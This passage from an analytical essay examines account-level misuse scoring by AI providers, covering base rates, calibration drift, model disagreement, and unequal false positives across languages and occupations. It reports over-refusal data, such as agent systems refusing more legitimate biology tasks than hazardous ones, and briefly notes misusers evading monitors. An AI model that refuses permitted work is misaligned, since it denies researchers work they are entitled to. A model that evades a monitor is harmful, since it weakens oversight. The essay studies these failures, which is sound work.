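The last row shows the worst case for a second test that flags 1% of innocent users overall, because Magnet has also wrongly flagged everyone the second test wrongly flags. The second test still triples the precision, but could have raised it 76-fold.

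To make the tests more independent, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as a client's confirmation that it hired the user as a penetration tester. Having a second language model read the same messages will probably help less, even if that model is very good. Human reviewers can add something, but they too usually start from the same text, and they know the system has flagged it.

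The first stage also determines the second stage's workload. At Magnet's rates, the second stage has to examine about 35,800 accounts to find 75 misusers. Many of the suicide studies likewise suggested using an algorithm only to select patients for further assessment, but Spittal and colleagues were not persuaded. The algorithms clearly met one of 12 accepted principles for medical screening, an adequate understanding of how common the condition is, and partly met another, an agreed course of action after a positive result. They did not meet the rest, such as having enough staff and facilities for every stage and showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. A provider with an automated second stage could handle the numbers much more easily, but would still have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

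### Where the objection is weaker

Misusers are probably not spread evenly across accounts. If most of them are in a small group, a provider can score only that group, where the base rate is higher. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly recommends limiting checks for impersonation attacks to high-value decision points, such as a request to transfer money.

Medicine has good evidence that risk can be concentrated in this way. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes models that assigned a risk score to each visit to a mental health specialist. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of deaths by suicide. That is roughly nine times what random scores would achieve, and a clinic with limited staff could surely use such a model. Still, only 5.4% of the patients in the top group attempted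 suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues cite the same result but are more pessimistic, because a threshold that high misses more than half of the cases and most of the intensive care goes to people who would not have harmed themselves.

Suppose that 1% of an AI provider's accounts are used for advanced hacking or biology work, and that 80 of the 100 misusers are among them. If the provider runs Magnet only on those 10,000 accounts, it catches 60 misusers and flags about 354 innocent users, a precision of about 14%. Focusing on this group raises the base rate, but its innocent users are also the ones who most resemble misusers. The 14% figure assumes that Magnet makes no more mistakes about security researchers than about everyone else. If it flags 20% of the innocent users in this group, precision drops to 3%.

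Spam and small-scale fraud are presumably far more common than attempts to build a biological weapon, and someone who runs a scam through 50 accounts adds 50 to the total. With Magnet's rates, most flags are right once more than about 1 account in 22 belongs to a misuser. The share might well be higher than that in some groups, such as accounts opened in bulk with the same stolen card. Rarity is a much weaker objection there, but high precision for spam is no evidence that the same provider's flags for weapons are precise.

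The argument also doesn't apply equally to every piece of evidence. Magnet's likelihood ratio is 21, but a single message can have a much higher one. Suppose that one misuser in ten asks for ransomware to use on a named hospital, and that one innocent user in a million does the same, perhaps as a joke. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000, and even if only 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, about 91% of the users who send such a message are misusers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a provider can be fairly confident about a few blatant requests and have little reason for confidence about an account with many borderline ones.

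Low precision matters less when the response to a flag is mild. *Suicide prediction models* (2019) reviews critics' argument that such tools have no clinical value because so many of their flags are wrong. It agrees that existing tools are not good enough, but a tool with low precision can still have some value if the help it triggers is cheap and harmless. If Magnet's flags led to bans, the 476 innocent users flagged for each misuser would lose their accounts. A five-second delay would instead take about 40 minutes of their time in total.

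Even mild responses to a flag, such as delays, can add up. A score that wrongly flags a random 2% of innocent users each month will flag more than a fifth of them at least once within a year. If the score keeps wrongly flagging the same people instead, far fewer users will face delays, but each will face many more.

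## Whether a stated risk holds over time and for one person

A provider can better match its actions to each user's risk if its score includes a probability. It might delay replies for users whose risk is 5%, have staff read the conversations of those at 20%, and suspend those at 60%. These rules make sense only if the probabilities are right, and a score can rank users well even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

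Suppose a provider sorts its accounts into three bands and bases each band's stated risk on last year's results. Then the arrest of several users makes the news, and three-quarters of the misusers in every band leave, while all the innocent users stay.

| Band | Stated risk, from last year | Accounts this year | Misusers this year | Actual risk this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% (40 of 100) | 70 | 10 | 14% |
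| Medium | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 925 | 25 | 2.7% |
| Low | 0.2% (20 of 9,000) | 8,985 | 5 | 0.06% |

The AUC is 0.90 in both years because misusers and innocent users are each spread across the bands in the same proportions as before. But the high band had 1.5 innocent users for every misuser last year and has 6 this year, a change that a provider checking only the AUC wouldn't notice.

Whether this matters depends on how the provider uses the score. If its staff can review 50 accounts a week, a good ranking is enough to pick the riskiest 50. To apply a rule such as "suspend anyone above 30%", they need the probability itself. American courts also need the probability when they decide whether to keep sex offenders locked up after their sentences end. In Washington state, the risk of reoffending has to exceed 50%. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men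 Charged or Convicted*, finds it ironic that such a severe decision depends so heavily on the least reliable number a risk scale provides.

### How well established tools rank people

For violent reoffending after discharge from secure hospitals, Ogonah and colleagues calculated AUCs of 0.64 for Static-99 and 0.69 for both the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the HCR-20, another widely used instrument. Tools used in criminal sentencing do about as well. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of such tools, covering almost 600,000 people. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Among the tools for which they combined results, an American federal tool did best, with an AUC of 0.73, and none of the others exceeded 0.66.

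All of these are lower than the 0.79 for Burgess's table, but these studies tested the tools on new people and Burgess did not, so the lower figures don't mean prediction has got worse. Fazel and colleagues also found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, tended to report better results. A provider's figures for its own score deserve caution too.

We know much less about calibration. Only one of Ogonah and colleagues' 50 studies reported it, as did two of the 36 sentencing studies, both for Static-99. In one of those two, a study of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many sexual reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, but because that study had only 475 men, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.87 to 1.96, so the tool may have been well calibrated.

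### When the stated risk was too high

Some of the VRAG's probabilities, which come from Canadian offenders, proved much too high in Switzerland. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, scored 206 violent offenders in the canton of Zurich and followed them for seven years after release. The AUC was 0.72, which is respectable for a tool of this kind. The table compares the stated and observed rates of violent reoffending in the five highest of the tool's nine risk bands.

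| Band | Stated risk | Observed in Zurich | Men in the Zurich band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 15% | 41 |
| 6 | 44% | 19% | 43 |
| 7 | 55% | 32% | 34 |
| 8 | 76% | 50% | 8 |
| 9 | 100% | 43% | 7 |

One reason is that violent reoffending was less common in Zurich overall, at 18% compared with 31% in the Canadian group. Swiss criminal records also include a charge only while an investigation is open, so they probably omit some reoffending that the Canadian records would have included. The top band's stated risk of 100% came from only about nine Canadians, all of whom had reoffended, which was too few to show that the next man with the same score was certain to reoffend.

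The stated risk can be too high or too low. The manual gives 55% for band 7, but earlier studies had found reoffending rates from 29% to 80%, though they followed people for different lengths of time and didn't all count reoffending in the same way.

Static-99 has a similar problem. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R*, combined 23 samples with 8,106 sex offenders. Across samples, Static-99R (the revised Static-99) and the related Static-2002R ranked the men about equally well, but men with the same score reoffended at very different rates. Helmus's later paper reports that men in California and Texas reoffended at about half the rate Static-99R's norms predicted. (The Texas study is the one of 17,455 men above.) The real gap may be smaller, because criminal records sometimes show a new sexual offence only as a violent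 offence or a parole violation. They also leave out offences that nobody reported, so a tool can overstate recorded reoffending while understating actual reoffending.

In 2021 Lee and Hanson updated the norms, the table that turns a score into a probability. According to Palo Alto University's *Can Evaluators Be Confident in the Relative Risk Differences*, the five-year risk for a score of 6 fell from 20.5% to 17.6%. Lee and Hanson thought changes of this size were unlikely to affect many decisions. The choice of comparison group matters more. For a score of 2, the older norms gave a five-year risk of 5.6% for typical offenders but 11.3% for groups that authorities had already picked out as high-risk. An evaluator who chose the wrong group could double or halve a man's stated risk.

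Probabilities can also go out of date in the same place, because people, their circumstances or the way their behaviour is recorded can change after the score is built. Statisticians call this drift. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) studied children born in different years and found that tools trained on the older groups predicted too many arrests among the younger ones. This happened with every type of model and every set of predictors in the study, and it affected the ranking as well as the probabilities.

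According to an essay in Vital City about this research, the tool, trained on data about children born in the 1980s, overpredicted risk by more than 50% for Chicago children born in the mid-1990s. The younger children grew up around less violence and less lead. Policing had changed too, and drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. A teenager who behaved just as his older cousin had would have been less likely to get an arrest record. Meanwhile, New York City left its pretrial release tools unchanged for nearly two decades.

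### Why account scores probably go out of date faster

Crime in Chicago took decades to change this much, but an AI provider can change what counts as a violation overnight. If it tightens its rules on vulnerability research, its reviewers will start labeling the same conversations differently, and a score trained on the old labels will predict breaches of rules that no longer apply. OpenAI introduced stricter cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-6.2 only two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

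New models also change what ordinary users do. When a model gets good at finding security flaws, developers with no previous interest in security may start asking it to check their code. A score trained on data from when mostly specialists and attackers made such requests will overstate these developers' risk. Request counts are an equally unstable signal, because a user who switches from typing questions to running an AI agent can send more requests in an afternoon than they used to in a month.

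Unlike the children in Chicago, misusers have a reason to make the score fail. The invented provider's score in the first section caught 80 of 100 misusers. If misusers learn which phrases to avoid and the score now catches only 20 of them, its precision falls from 29% to 9%. Innocent users behave as before, so the provider still flags 198 of them. The total number of flags drops from 278 to 218, which the provider might take as a sign of less misuse.

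The claim that account scores drift faster is an inference from these differences. Researchers tested the detectors described earlier on fixed or simulated sets of conversations, so the results don't show how quickly accuracy declines in real use. The closest thing to a test of adaptation is the two-month attack on Brown and colleagues' monitor, but those attackers knew exactly how it worked, and most people who misuse AI don't.

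A provider could measure drift with fairly little work, at least in its highest band. It could run January's score on June's accounts, pick 200 at random from those with a stated risk of 40%, and ask reviewers who can't see the scores to judge the accounts. If the true rate were still 40%, the sample would nearly always give a figure between 33% and 47%, so a fall to 14% would be obvious. The reviewers would have to be reliable, and the provider would have to do this before it banned anyone in the band.

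If only the overall amount of misuse has changed, the stated risks are easy to correct. In the table at the start of this section, the number of misusers in every band fell to a quarter while the number of innocent users stayed the same, so the provider can divide the odds in each band by four. A stated risk of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, which become 10 to 60, or a risk of 14%. Researchers did something broadly similar when they adapted OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending, for use in the Netherlands. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, they assumed that each risk factor mattered as much as in the original version and recalibrated the tool using data on 9,072 prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, which improved its performance somewhat.

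This kind of repair won't work if misusers have learned to look like everyone else, because the facts that once identified them no longer do. The provider then has to rebuild the score. The Dutch researchers also had official records of who had reoffended, while a provider relies mostly on its own reviewers' verdicts.

### How one person's risk changes

A person's own risk can fall with time even if nothing else changes. Helmus cites a study of 7,225 men charged with or convicted of sexual offences, in which 9% had sexually reoffended after five years, 13% after ten, 16% after 15, 18% after 20 and 18.5% after 25. From these figures we can work out the risk for men who have stayed out of trouble:

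| Years since release without a new sexual offence | Risk in the next five years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 15 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.6% |

A probability of reoffending calculated at release is about double what it should be for a man who has gone five years without a new offence. High-risk men tend to reoffend early, so over time a growing share of those who haven't reoffended are men who were never very dangerous.

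The same is probably true of AI accounts, over a much shorter time. A flag from January should count for less in December if the user has worked on the system every day since and done nothing suspicious. If the account has been idle since January, the provider learns very little from the lack of new flags, because the user may have moved to another account or got what he wanted. A provider that lowers a user's stated risk over time should therefore base the reduction on the number of days the user was active. Magnet's permanent record doesn't adjust for time or activity.

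### Applying a group's risk to one person

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives the risk of a group, and a security tester scored at 40% may well question whether the group's risk applies to her. Forensic psychologists have debated this since 2007, when Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that such scores are close to useless for individuals.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, argue that Hart, Michie and Cooke were wrong to call the VRAG's results for individuals "virtually meaningless", and explain how they reached that conclusion. In band 5 of the VRAG, 35% of 116 Canadian men had committed another violent act. A different 116 men would have given a slightly different figure, so a standard formula puts the true rate for the group between 27% and 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke put a sample size of one into the same formula, got a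 range from 3% to 91%, and took this as the margin of error for one man's risk.

The formula is for researchers who count how many people in a sample reoffend. In a sample of one man, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, so it can't be 35%. Imrey and Dawid also show that the formula is inaccurate for such small samples. If a man's true risk is 20%, a range that should contain it 95% of the time does so only 80% of the time.

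Imrey and Dawid's main objection is that the margin of error for one man's own risk can't be calculated at all from data that follow each man only once. This is a stronger claim than saying that the margin is wide. Suppose that in one population every man has a 60% chance of reoffending, while in another 60% of the men are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. Researchers who follow each man once will see about 60% reoffend in both populations, so they can't tell which one they are studying, however much of this data they collect.

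A wide range also wouldn't show that a tool is bad. Suppose a score could reliably divide accounts into one group in which 90% of users misuse the system and another in which 10% do. Any provider would want it. But for a single account in either group, neither misuse nor innocence could be ruled out with 95% confidence. Requiring that confidence would mean rejecting this score and nearly every other forecast of a yes-or-no event. Imrey and Dawid point out that we would surely consider protecting someone who had a 50% chance of being the target of an attempted murder next week, even though we couldn't predict whether the attempt would happen.

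I think Imrey and Dawid clearly win the statistical argument.

Part of the original worry still holds. A stated risk is always the risk of a group, and which group a person belongs to depends on the facts the developer chose. Imrey and Dawid suggest calling such risks "individualized" rather than individual. They also accept that a tool built on few people gives unreliable figures, that a tool can "age-out", and that two tools may disagree about the same person with no objective reason to prefer either.

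The difference between the two populations matters for AI accounts. The hired tester and the burglar from the first section may both have a stated risk of 40%, but the burglar already intends to break in and the tester doesn't. The 40% reflects how little the provider knows about them, unlike a coin's 50% chance of landing heads. If the provider phoned the tester's client, her figure could fall close to zero.

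Imrey and Dawid accept that researchers can estimate one person's own risk if the event happens repeatedly, as migraines and epileptic seizures do. A provider can do the same with flags. If a classifier flags 60 of a tester's 1,000 messages, the provider can say with some confidence that her long-run flag rate is between about 5% and 8%, as long as her work stays much the same. That rate describes her rather than people like her, but the provider still has to use other people's accounts to judge what it implies about misuse.

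### Equally accurate models that disagree

A person's stated risk can also depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to choose. Marx, Calmon and Ustun call this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). They studied simple models that predict arrest, using data on American defendants scored with COMPAS. According to the summary of their results in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), a model 1% less accurate than the original could give a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the original.

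Two models can disagree about many people and still be almost equally accurate. Suppose they disagree about 170 people out of 1,000. In each of these cases, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the first is right about 90 of them and the second about 80, their overall accuracy differs by just one percentage point. The prediction for each of those 170 people still depends on which model the developer chooses.

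The models gave conflicting predictions of violent crime for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

Two models can give the same yes-or-no prediction for every case and still assign different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example with 400 cases in which one case's risk is 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another. A provider that acts only above 50% would treat a user with those scores the same way under both models. If it starts extra monitoring at 20%, it would monitor her only if it used the second model.

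Providers can check for this by training several models of similar accuracy and seeing which accounts they disagree about. Helmus similarly advises people who assess offenders to use more than one scale when a lot is at stake, and to be more cautious if the results differ. Some research supports averaging the scales, though how best to combine them remains unclear. A provider could suspend an account only when all its models put the risk above the threshold, and look for outside evidence when only some do. It would miss some misusers, so it might still want to block individual dangerous replies while it looks.

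A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same conversation if its settings allow some randomness in its answers. This may explain the noise in Magnet's recall, but Isak and Dressman didn't design their tests to measure stability, so the noise may have another cause.

Even modest instability can matter once a provider counts verdicts. Suppose a judge calls a certain kind of borderline conversation harmful 30% of the time, and the provider flags any account with three such verdicts in a month. Two testers who each have ten of these conversations a month would each have a 62% chance of being flagged. In almost half of months, the provider would flag only one of them, although their records are the same.

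Running the judge five times on each conversation and taking the majority verdict would lower each tester's chance of a flag to about 21%, and the provider would treat the two testers differently in about a third of months. More runs would lower both figures further by removing randomness, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Replacing the judge model can also move accounts across a threshold, even if the new model is just as accurate as the old one. Before switching, a provider can run both models on the same stored conversations and count the accounts that would cross a threshold.

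## Error rates across groups of users

A score that makes few mistakes overall can still make most of those mistakes about one group of users. The best-known dispute over this problem began in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could support their claims with data on the same defendants.

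### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores given in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
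| Flagged, of those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Flagged, of those with a new arrest (recall) | 72% | 52% |
| New arrest, of those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be scored as higher risk. Northpointe emphasised precision, which was about the same for both groups, so a judge could read a high score the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who use the product, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly marked as future criminals.

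Counting medium scores as flags was debatable, but the gap remained without them. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also failed to apply its two-year cutoff properly to people who had reoffended, which left too many of them in the data. This error raised the calculated two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated precision, and Northpointe's defence relied on precision calculated from the same data. The false positive rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

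Neither side said much about other groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data and reported a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. For women, COMPAS failed even by Northpointe's standard. Among defendants with a high score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years, so the same score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

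### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. The section on rare misuse gave the odds that a flag is right as b/(1 − b) × r/f, where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. If p is the precision, these odds are also p/(1 − p). Solving for f gives:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × r

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to show that the fairness criteria in the dispute conflict with each other. If two groups have different base rates, a flag can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in both, unless it never flags an innocent person or never catches anyone.

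In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova argued that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. The table mostly supports this. The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, so their false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high if precision and recall had been the same for both groups. The actual ratio was 1.91 because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again, and its slightly higher precision for them only partly offset this.

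The identity also applies to AI accounts. Suppose a provider has two groups of 100,000 accounts each, and misusers hold 0.1% of the accounts in group A and 0.5% in group B. The provider can give the flag the same precision or the same false positive rate across the groups, but not both.

| | Group A | Group B, same precision | Group B, same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers flagged (recall 70%) | 70 of 100 | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
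| Innocent users flagged | 70 of 99,900 | 350 of 99,500 | 70 of 99,500 |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 83% |

If precision is the same for both groups, the provider flags innocent users in group B five times as often as those in group A. If the false positive rate is the same instead, a flag in group A is much weaker evidence than a flag in group B, so a reviewer who treats all flags alike will be too hard on group A.

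A more accurate flag makes the conflict matter less but doesn't remove it. At 90% precision in both groups, the provider would still flag innocent users five times as often in group B as in group A, but that would mean 39 people in group B and eight in group A.

The same problem arises before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the base rates are equal across groups or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do what the score is meant to predict also have the same average score in both groups.

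The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of misusers, because 100 accounts scored at 10% contain ten of them. Let x be the average score of innocent users and y the average score of misusers. Then:

(1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

The right side differs between the groups whenever their base rates do, so x and y can't both be the same in the two groups. The only exception is a score that gives every innocent user 0 and every misuser 100%, which makes the left side 0/0, and no real score is that accurate. For example, if misusers average 50% in both groups and the base rates are 10% and 30%, innocent users will average 5.6% in the first group and 21.4% in the second.

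### Language and dialect

The AI users most at risk of being falsely flagged are probably security researchers, biologists, people who write in less common languages or dialects, people in certain countries, and people who write about violence. No provider seems to have published false positive rates for accounts in any of these groups, but researchers have measured how often safety classifiers misclassify the kinds of text these people write.

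This research started with tools that detect offensive posts on social media. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, which suggests that at least part of the problem lay in the training labels.

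Newer models still have trouble with language that a community uses about itself. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as derogatory or reclaimed. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, flagged every reclaimed use. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community's labels less often than expected by chance. WildGuard is designed to judge requests to an AI, and these were standalone posts, so the result may overstate its errors in normal use. But people do paste posts like these into chatbots to translate or discuss them.

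Tests that mention a person's race may miss this problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which language models were positive about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative when only the dialect implied it. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion classifiers it tested falsely detected anger more often in African American Vernacular English. A monitor that treats anger as a warning sign of violence could make the same mistake.

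Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in 11 languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless text that looks like hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to criticise it. The table shows some results for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, which are open safety classifiers released in 2025.

| Language | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed | AUC |
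|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |

The model can barely tell hateful from harmless Hindi, and it flags little of either. Auditors who counted only false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. Using the larger Qwen3Guard model instead of the small one raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages, but left Arabic and Hindi close to chance.

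Sabadin and colleagues chose harmless text that is easy to mistake for hate, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary messages. The guard models were also built for a different task, and two of the paper's three authors work for a company that makes its own safety systems.

Other systems instead flag too many safe prompts in less common languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own classifier of requests to AI models, found that the smaller version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English and 16.2% in other European languages. Because the direction of the error varies between systems, a provider has to measure each classifier's error rates in each language.

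*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap varied by type of harm.

### Occupation

Some of the clearest evidence of unequal treatment concerns biologists, partly because Anthropic has described its own choice. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It judged that a misused model could do catastrophic harm, and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. A retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

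LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. Experts wrote 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that hid a biological hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones. The experts wrote the hazardous tasks without obvious warning words, which made them harder to catch, but a real attacker would presumably avoid those words too.

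Much of the blocking came from a filter in front of the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model refused 4%. LatchBio concluded that the systems react more to words such as "pathogen" than to the biology in a request. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, four open classifiers also each blocked between 11 and 22 of 40 legitimate tasks.

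Someone can belong to several exposed groups at once. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* is a first-person account by a scientist who answered the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help design it. The scientist asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. A request to design part of a vaccine against a dangerous virus contains many of the words a filter is set to detect.

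The evidence on security researchers is thinner. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collects complaints that users of OpenAI's Codex made between May and July 2026. Security professionals, system administrators and game designers reported interrupted sessions and flagged accounts. These complaints show that false flags happen but not how often, because users who had no problems had no reason to complain.

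There seem to be no direct measurements of error rates for writers on violence or for people in particular countries. The closest evidence for writers is about text that quotes hate speech to argue against it. The smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of such text in tests by Sabadin and colleagues.

These errors all concern single messages or tasks, but a score that counts flags can turn a moderate gap between groups into a very large one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of a casual user's messages and 3% of a biologist's, and the provider restricts any account with five flags in 100 messages. The casual user then has a 0.3% chance of being restricted and the biologist an 18% chance, which is more than a fiftyfold difference, although the biologist's messages are wrongly flagged only three times as often.

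### Bad measurement or different base rates?

A provider that finds more false positives in one group needs to know whether its classifier misreads the group or the group contains a higher share of misusers. Chouldechova's identity explains only the gap caused by different base rates. If the classifier misreads the group, better data and training can reduce the gap.

The easiest way to detect a misreading is to change the wording without changing the meaning. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services this way. They replaced a word for a majority group with one for a minority group in neutral sentences, then compared the scores. Every service gave higher hate scores to sentences that mentioned LGBTQIA+ people. The effects were small for some other groups, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Different rates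 of misuse between groups can't explain these results, because only one word changed.

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only harmful examples into other languages. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then added harmless examples in each language, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining errors in Indic and Southeast Asian languages mainly to a shortage of training data, because a version of the classifier five times as large did only slightly better.

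Training on the right data can take little compute. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes small classifiers trained for ten African languages and presents them as an efficient alternative to much larger models. Anthropic's 85% reduction also came from rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which means that many of the blocks on biology questions had been avoidable mistakes.

Some changes that seem to fix a classifier's errors only make it more lenient. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, that reclaimed slurs do not break the rules, it became much more accurate on reclaimed uses. But it also scored derogatory uses as less likely to break the rules, and it got no better at distinguishing the two.

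It is harder to establish that some groups misuse AI more often than others. Misuse is plausibly more common among people who use an AI for advanced hacking work than among people who ask it for recipes. It is much less clear that misuse is more common in any country or language group. A country may have more bans only because the labels are biased or its users are watched more closely. A provider that used nationality as a warning sign on such evidence would repeat a mistake made in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

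### Which kind of equality matters

Equal precision across groups matters most to the reviewers who act on flags, because it lets them give every flag the same weight. For innocent users, an equal false positive rate matters most, because they can fairly object to facing a higher risk of a ban than innocent people in other groups.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make the best-known case against equalising error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will still differ between groups, because they depend on how many people in each group are near or above the threshold.

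Suppose a provider flags every account whose risk of misuse is above 30%. Group A has 900 accounts with a 1% risk and 100 with a 40% risk, and group B has 700 with a 1% risk and 300 with a 40% risk. The provider applies the same threshold to both groups, but it flags 6% of the innocent users in group A and 21% of those in group B. To lower group B's rate to 6%, it would have to leave about 208 of that group's 40%-risk accounts unflagged, including about 83 misusers, while still flagging every 40%-risk account in group A.

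The false positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. If 1,000 people from group B sign up and only ask for recipes, the group's rate falls from 21% to under 10%, but the provider still flags the same 180 innocent people.

A single threshold's main weakness is that it takes the risk estimates as given. Perhaps the 180 innocent users at 40% in group B are hired security testers, whom a client's confirmation would clear. Until the provider asks for that confirmation, these users bear the consequences of its ignorance. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalising error rates in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They pointed out that doing so shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve the predictions.

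Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration alone is not enough. A lender could judge applicants only by the average default rate in their neighbourhood, and its estimates would be calibrated even though it turned away many reliable people in poor areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend using better information. That is right in principle, but a provider may have little reason to pay for it if a single threshold already counts as fair.

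Deborah Hellman objects in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal precision concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns how we treat people. On this view, unequal error rates are a reason to suspect that a system is unfair, but they don't prove it.

A single threshold for AI accounts is hard to defend until the provider has shown that a stated risk of 40% corresponds to a 40% rate of misuse in every group. The results by language give reason to doubt that it does. Once the provider has fixed its misreadings, a single threshold is probably the best starting point. If false positive rates still differ between groups, the provider should look for evidence that would clear more of the innocent users. How much the difference matters also depends on what happens to the users who are wrongly flagged. Chouldechova points out that even a tool without predictive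 bias can do disproportionate harm when a high score brings a stricter penalty.

### What a provider would have to measure

For each group, a provider would need the false positive rate, recall and precision at the threshold it uses. It would also need to know how often a flag leads to a restriction and how long restrictions last, because two groups with the same number of false flags may lose different amounts of access.

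Comparing error rates across languages requires large samples. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, chance alone will produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages in a test with 100 cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400 cases per language. Some language will therefore rank last in a small test even when the classifier treats them all the same.

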